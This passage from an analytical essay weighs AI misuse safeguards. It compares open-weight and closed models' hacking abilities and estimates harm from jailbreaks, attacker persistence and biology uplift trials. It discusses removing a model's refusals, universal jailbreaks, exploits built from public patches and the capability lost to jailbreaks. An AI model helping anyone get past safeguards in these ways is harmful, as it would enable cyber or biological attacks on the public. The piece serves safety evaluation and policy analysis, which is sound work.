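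The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that required planning over many stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combine them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer. They also weakened the model's refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026).

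Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of open models, but Irregular's result points the same way. Such scores still call for caution, because a model that recognises altered code may be much worse at finding a flaw in a program it has never seen. In a separate Irregular test with flaws planted in open-source code, GLM-5.3's memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined.

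Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and published the weights only after two weeks of evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. During those two weeks, the company could still have decided not to publish them.

There is less public evidence on biology than on hacking. We know how gpt-oss did on biology tests in 2025, but the tests above cover only hacking, so they don't show whether the same models could help a novice make a pathogen.

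### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well as a given open model, then counting the months between their releases. Estimates vary because researchers use different tests.

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that leading open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability, compared with its October 2025 estimate of three months. CAISI (2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. AISI's July 2026 analysis of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

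| What was measured | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Average of the leading models | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| General capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI, May 2026 |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
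| Cyber capability index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

AISI warns that its result does not extend to other capabilities, so it is not a basis for predicting when an open model will match the best closed ones at virology. AISI also treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it had fewer networks than tasks.

These lags measure the time since closed models reached an open model's current score. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one general index, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that score. The best closed model at the time scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long open models will take to match it.

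Closed models made an unusually large jump in cyber ability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI said it couldn't predict from its July figures how soon open models would make the same jump. About four months after Mythos Preview, the open model GLM-5.3 produced nearly as many complete browser exploits in Anthropic's test. But on Epoch AI's broader cyber index, it only reached the level of closed models from early 2026, before the jump.

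### Whether a few months are worth having

The argument for keeping safeguards on closed models is that they give defenders time to use a powerful model before attackers can get the same abilities without restrictions. The best example is Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The model doesn't account for the whole increase, because Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also points to big improvements in how its staff directed such models.

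The invented example used earlier, in which safeguards reduced successful attacks from 6.8 a year to 0.12, gives a rough idea of how much the delay helps. If an equally capable open model came out after four months, the safeguards would have prevented about 2.2 attacks. With a seven-month lag, they would have prevented 3.9. Attackers would then use the open model, and the rate would return to 6.8 a year unless defenders had made attacks less likely to succeed in the meantime. If they had cut each attacker's chance of success by 80%, the rate would be about 1.4 a year. Over several years, that cut would prevent far more attacks than the delay itself.

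Some people think the lag is too short for defenders to do enough with it. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, observes that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. He concludes that the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly. Someone could accept his premise but conclude instead that safeguards on closed models achieve little if hospitals will be just as exposed a few months later.

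A security fix protects users only once it reaches their computers, and publishing it can show attackers where to look. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model turned eight of them into working attacks. By October, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could do similar work, turning Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into one-click attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. So a defender who uses the time before open-weight models catch up only to write more patches could still lose to an attacker with a downloaded model. The time between publishing a fix and installing it also has to fall.

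Supporters of open models dispute that restricted access favours defenders. Many organisations have code, logs and vulnerability reports that they can't send to an outside company, and eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that they can run an open model on their own systems. They also don't have to wait for approval or work around false positives. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

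Attackers like open models for the same reasons. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). The Hugging Face case shows that an open model can be useful in an emergency, but it doesn't show that open release helps defenders more than attackers overall. A small organisation that can download the model still needs somebody to run it, read its findings and install the fixes.

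I think the claim that open models make safeguards on closed models pointless is too strong for hacking. Closed models keep improving, so safeguards delay attackers' access to each new set of abilities by a few months. Without safeguards, attackers would always have the newest abilities. The claim is stronger where one level of ability is enough to cause a catastrophe. If an open model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, filtering the same help out of a closed model would achieve little, though it could still matter for novel weapons. Physical defences are also slow to build, and a law requiring DNA sellers to screen their orders could easily take longer to pass than any lag in the table.

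### When everyone measures against everyone else

An open-weight developer can argue that its model adds little risk because similar models are already available. This is often true, but several developers can each make this argument even when their models together add substantial risk. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week. Each can truthfully say that its own release added no risk, because attackers would otherwise have used the other company's model. But the risk would have been lower if neither company had released its model.

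Small improvements from one open-weight model to the next can add up to a large one. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, four open-weight models scored steadily higher on the general index: Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 in July 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. No step was larger than the uncertainty in the scores, so each developer could have said that its model was barely better than the last. But the total gain was about 70% of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability, not danger, but small steps in a dangerous ability would add up in the same way.

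OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that answered every biology request, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get from the closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting up requests. An open release seems to add less to what attackers can already do when the safeguards on closed models are weaker. Better open models also lower the severity ratings of closed models' jailbreaks, as described earlier, so developers of open and closed models can each use the other's failures to excuse their own.

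Wallace and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They warn that a series of open releases could push abilities to High or Critical without any clear jump, and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as added risk. OpenAI considered both for gpt-oss. An absolute limit avoids the problem because it stays the same when a competitor releases a model. However, a careful developer may hold back a model while a less careful one releases something equally capable, so users lose the benefits of the first model and the risk barely falls. A limit would work better if it applied to every developer, but The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models and, so far, no open ones.

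### Measuring what the lag is worth

Attackers need particular abilities, so a general index can't settle this dispute. Testers should choose a dangerous ability, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software, and record when a closed model first has it. They should then train each strong open model as an attacker would, on a realistic budget, and test it for the same ability until one matches the closed model. The time between those two dates would be the lag for that ability. For biology, testers could use laboratory tasks that need similar skills but involve harmless organisms.

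The value of safeguards also depends on what defenders do before open models catch up. Suppose defenders use a restricted model to find 200 serious flaws. When an open model catches up, researchers could check how many of those flaws it also finds and how many computers still have them. If only 5% of computers are still exposed, the safeguards provided lasting protection, but if 70% are, they mostly postponed the attacks.

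Some of those flaws would have been fixed without early access, so the test also needs a comparison group. When more software projects apply for a restricted model than the developer can accept, the developer could choose among them by lottery. If the projects that weren't chosen caught up with the others within weeks of getting an open model, and attackers did little damage before then, early access would have helped less than closed developers claim, and the case for open access would be stronger.

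## From evasion effort to an estimate of harm

Red-teaming might show that safeguards add 400 hours to an attack, but not how much harm those hours prevent. That also depends on how many people want to attempt the attack, how soon they give up, how much the AI model helps them and how much damage they would do. An uplift model is a calculation that combines all of this into an estimate of added harm. Red-teaming supplies one of the seven inputs in the version Clymer and colleagues propose.

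| Input | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers persist | Expert judgement |
| Damage per successful attack | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with the unguarded model | Expert judgement, helped by tests of the model's abilities |
| Requests an attacker makes per hour | Expert judgement, helped by the same tests |
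| Extra time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-teaming |

Clymer and colleagues allow for differences between people by using a range of values for persistence and for the extra time, but they use single averages for the number of attempts and the damage. Where experts are unsure, the developer is supposed to choose numbers that overstate the risk. These overstatements multiply, so a developer that overstates the attempts, the chance of success and the damage by a factor of three each gets an estimate 27 times too high. Clymer and colleagues worry that such estimates would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. They also advise caution whenever a safety case depends heavily on the details of the uplift model.

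### Changing one assumption at a time

The result in the earlier invented example depends heavily on those details. The example assumes that 1,000 people a year consider an attack and would persist for 100 hours on average. The attack takes 600 hours with the guarded model, and 5% of the people who last that long succeed, which gives 0.12 successes a year. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Change to the example | Successes a year | Compared with 0.12 |
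|---|---|---|
| 2,000 people consider an attack | 0.25 | 2 times |
| 10% of those who last succeed | 0.25 | 2 times |
| 1% of those who last succeed | 0.02 | one fifth |
| Ten of the 1,000 people never give up | 0.62 | 5 times |
| A universal jailbreak is public for one month a year | 0.68 | 5.5 times |
| The safeguards add 200 hours | 0.92 | 7 times |
| People persist for 200 hours on average | 2.5 | 20 times |
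| People persist for 50 hours on average | 0.0003 | 1/400 |

Doubling the number of attackers or their success rate doubles the expected number of successes, but doubling the average time they persist from 100 to 200 hours multiplies it by 20, because the share of people who last 600 hours rises from 0.25% to 5%. If averages of 50, 100 and 200 hours were equally likely, the expected number of successes would be 0.87 a year, seven times the figure for 100 hours. So a developer that uses only its best guess for persistence can badly underestimate the expected harm.

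The ten people who never give up are only 1% of the total, so experts could easily overlook them, yet they would account for 0.5 of the 0.62 successes. Making the attack take longer wouldn't stop them.

The share of successes that safeguards prevent doesn't depend on the number of attackers or the damage. It is 98% in the original example and 86% if people persist for 200 hours on average. A developer could therefore estimate how much its safeguards reduce the risk without guessing how many attackers there are, but would still need that number to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

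It is hard to find even a rough number of attackers. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), which proposes a way to score biological risk from a model's answers, uses the 30 mass murders in 2017 as the rate of attempts, compared with 1,000 people in the invented example. Thirty could be too high, because few mass murderers would take on months of laboratory work, or too low, because some people might try only if they had a helpful AI model. Clymer and colleagues leave out this last possibility by assuming a fixed number of attempts a year.

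### When one jailbreak serves many attackers

Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, but attackers who share a jailbreak don't each have to find it.

In the example, the unguarded model would allow 6.8 successes a year. If a public jailbreak removes all the added effort for one month, the average is

(11/12 × 0.12) + (1/12 × 6.8) ≈ 0.68

The attack takes 600 hours for eleven months of the year and 200 hours for one, and more than four fifths of the year's risk comes from that one month. A developer that averaged the hours before applying the formula would miss most of the year's risk, because the average is 567 hours, for which the formula gives only 0.17 successes a year.

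The figure of 0.68 is calculated as if a twelfth of the attackers had the unguarded model for their whole project. This is too pessimistic if they need advice throughout, since the work takes more than a month. It is more realistic if they can collect the answers during the month and do the work later. It could even be too optimistic, because attackers might wait for a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues assume in their simulation that a jailbreak doesn't change when people make their attempts. If a quarter of the year's attackers timed their attempts to use it, the example would give about 1.8 successes.

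Safeguards can also fail together, and even a small overlap can let many more attacks through. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they failed independently, 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. But if 2% of attacks exploit a weakness that all the layers share, such as a subject that none of them learned to recognise, about 2% get through, or roughly 20 times as many. Each layer would still miss only 10% when tested alone. Ordinary software faults can also make layers fail together, as they did with Anthropic's contractor traffic.

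The steps of an attack aren't independent either. In the illustration by Sharma and colleagues, a 60% chance of getting an answer at each of ten steps left only 0.6% of attackers with all ten answers. If 60% of attackers instead had a jailbreak that worked at every step, and the others had none, 60% would get all ten. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that their calculation of cyber risk neglects the correlation between stages.

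### What trials show about real help

Safeguards can prevent only harm that the model could cause without them. The best evidence on whether models could cause harm in biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off, while the other 76 people had the internet but no AI. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance in a real laboratory, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was harmless.

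Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, so there was no sign that AI helped novices finish. It did seem to help them get further, since the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That range includes no effect and even a lower chance of success with AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

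So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating a non-significant result as proof of safety. It recommends checking whether the result rules out the smallest effect that would be worrying, and gives a fivefold increase as an example. The trial's 95% interval for completing the core sequence ends at 2.62 times the rate without AI, so by the fivefold standard it is fairly reassuring about the models it tested.

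This matters a lot for the uplift calculation. In the invented example, the unguarded model raises the number of successes from 0.009 a year to 6.8, more than 700-fold. If it raised them 2.62-fold, perfect safeguards would prevent about one success every 70 years. The effect on the whole route to an attack could still be larger than the trial found, though. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and everyone had the same 156 hours, so the trial couldn't test whether AI would persuade more people to start or keep them going for longer.

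#### Newer models

Developers think that newer models can help much more. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". Blocking biology questions loses the company customers, which is some reason to take its judgement seriously. But the judgement is about capability, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't report a trial in which people did the laboratory work. The company was also considering more than novices, as it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

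Hong and colleagues don't contradict Anthropic, because they tested beginners with models a year older, and they warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's first weapons threshold concerns roughly this group.

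AI already helps much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with an expert comparison. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, so uplift could grow as people learn to use the models or leave more of the work to them.

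Two later studies tested written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon, asked people with a little relevant education to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an AI model and others only a search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological attacks.

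The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Some used Reflection's Beam model and others used Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. That goes beyond the evidence, because comparing two models can't show how novices would do without either. Reflection says the result isn't statistically significant and the trial didn't test whether the plans would work in a laboratory.

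No published laboratory trial seems to have tested novices with the strongest models of 2026. Reflection said in November that its own trials were at an early stage. The present risk could therefore be much higher than the 2025 trial suggests, or physical work could still limit novices about as much as it did then.

### The jailbreak tax

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may still get worse answers than an unguarded model would give. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this loss and measured it with harmless questions. They made models refuse maths or biology, jailbroke them, and checked the answers. The tax is

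(accuracy without safeguards − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy without safeguards

If a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the model has lost a quarter of its accuracy, which is called a jailbreak tax of 25%. Nikolić and colleagues found taxes of up to 92%, but some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. How often a jailbreak got answers didn't predict how good the answers were, and the tax wasn't smaller for larger models.

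A year later, the strongest models lost less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on several of Anthropic's models, using multiple-choice biology questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest effort lost only 7.7%. Under the strongest known attack on Anthropic's deployed classifiers, Opus 4.6 lost about 2%. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, found an equally small loss in cybersecurity.

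Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past current classifiers, so the average loss of 7.7% mostly describes attacks that would fail. The 2% figure is more relevant to a determined attacker. But jailbreaks still tend to reduce performance more on questions that need more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a longer task, a subset of them reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average.

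Suppose the tax in the invented example reduces attackers' chance of success by the same percentage. If the public jailbreak carried a 92% tax, the guarded model would allow 0.16 successes a year instead of 0.68. With a 7.7% tax, it would allow 0.63. But losses could add up over a long project. If an attacker needed ten answers and each was 7.7% less likely to be right, the chance that all ten were right would fall by more than half, unless the attacker could spot the mistakes and ask again.

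Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that safety cases for the strongest models not rely on the tax. Clymer and colleagues' simulation already leaves it out, so a model whose safeguards have failed behaves exactly like an unguarded one.

### Whether a rough number is better than none

Clymer and colleagues defend their calculation by arguing that an uncertain model is usually more helpful than no model. Without a model, somebody still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and that decision depends on the same guesses about attackers. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that developers need some way to connect red-teaming results to a level of risk before they can set a pass mark.

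Writing the guesses down also shows where people disagree. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine security experts to estimate how much AI would help with one kind of cyberattack, let them discuss their answers, and asked again. The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a probability can't exceed one and the other numbers have no upper limit. But the pattern fits the invented example, in which the facts about attackers are the hardest to estimate.

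The objection is that the final figure looks like a measurement but depends heavily on an assumption about how long people persist. If the developer's limit is 0.5 successes a year, the example passes easily when people persist for 100 hours on average and fails badly when they persist for 200. A reader who sees only "0.12" can't tell that the release depended on this assumption, and the developer has a commercial reason to choose the lower number of hours. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

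Even the better-documented numbers are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start their cyber calculation from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They say their evidence is weakest on how much different release conditions change the harm, which is close to what anyone arguing that safeguards prevent misuse has to show. For biology, they found too little evidence to propose a numerical threshold.

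The calculation is therefore useful for finding out which guesses matter, but it shouldn't decide a release when a plausible change in one guess reverses the answer. A developer could publish the value of each input at which the risk would cross its limit. In the example, that happens when average persistence reaches about 130 hours. Experts who couldn't agree on the true average might still agree on whether it was likely to be above 130 hours.

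### What to measure first

Persistence deserves the most attention, because it has the largest effect and almost nobody has measured it. Developers already have some of the evidence, and could record how often people they banned for serious misuse came back and how long they kept trying. The operator of the platform used for chikungunya research, for example, returned within days. These records would understate some attackers' persistence, since a person who switches to another company's model seems to have given up. Case files on past attacks and failed plots would provide evidence about the few people who never stop.

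The share of the year when a universal jailbreak is available is easier to measure. Anthropic's 2025 prediction was that one would be available on at most 10–20% of days. In the invented example, that maximum would mean about 0.8 to 1.5 successes a year if attackers could make full use of those days. Developers could compare such predictions with what happened and estimate how many people used each jailbreak before it was fixed.

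Researchers need a new laboratory trial, much larger than the last one, to measure how much current models help. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. It should include people with basic university training as well as beginners, and add a third group that uses the AI model with its safeguards on. Hong and colleagues had no such group, so their trial couldn't show how much of the help safeguards take away. Comparing all three groups would measure this directly, at least for harmless versions of the work, and developers would have to infer less of it from hours of red-teaming.
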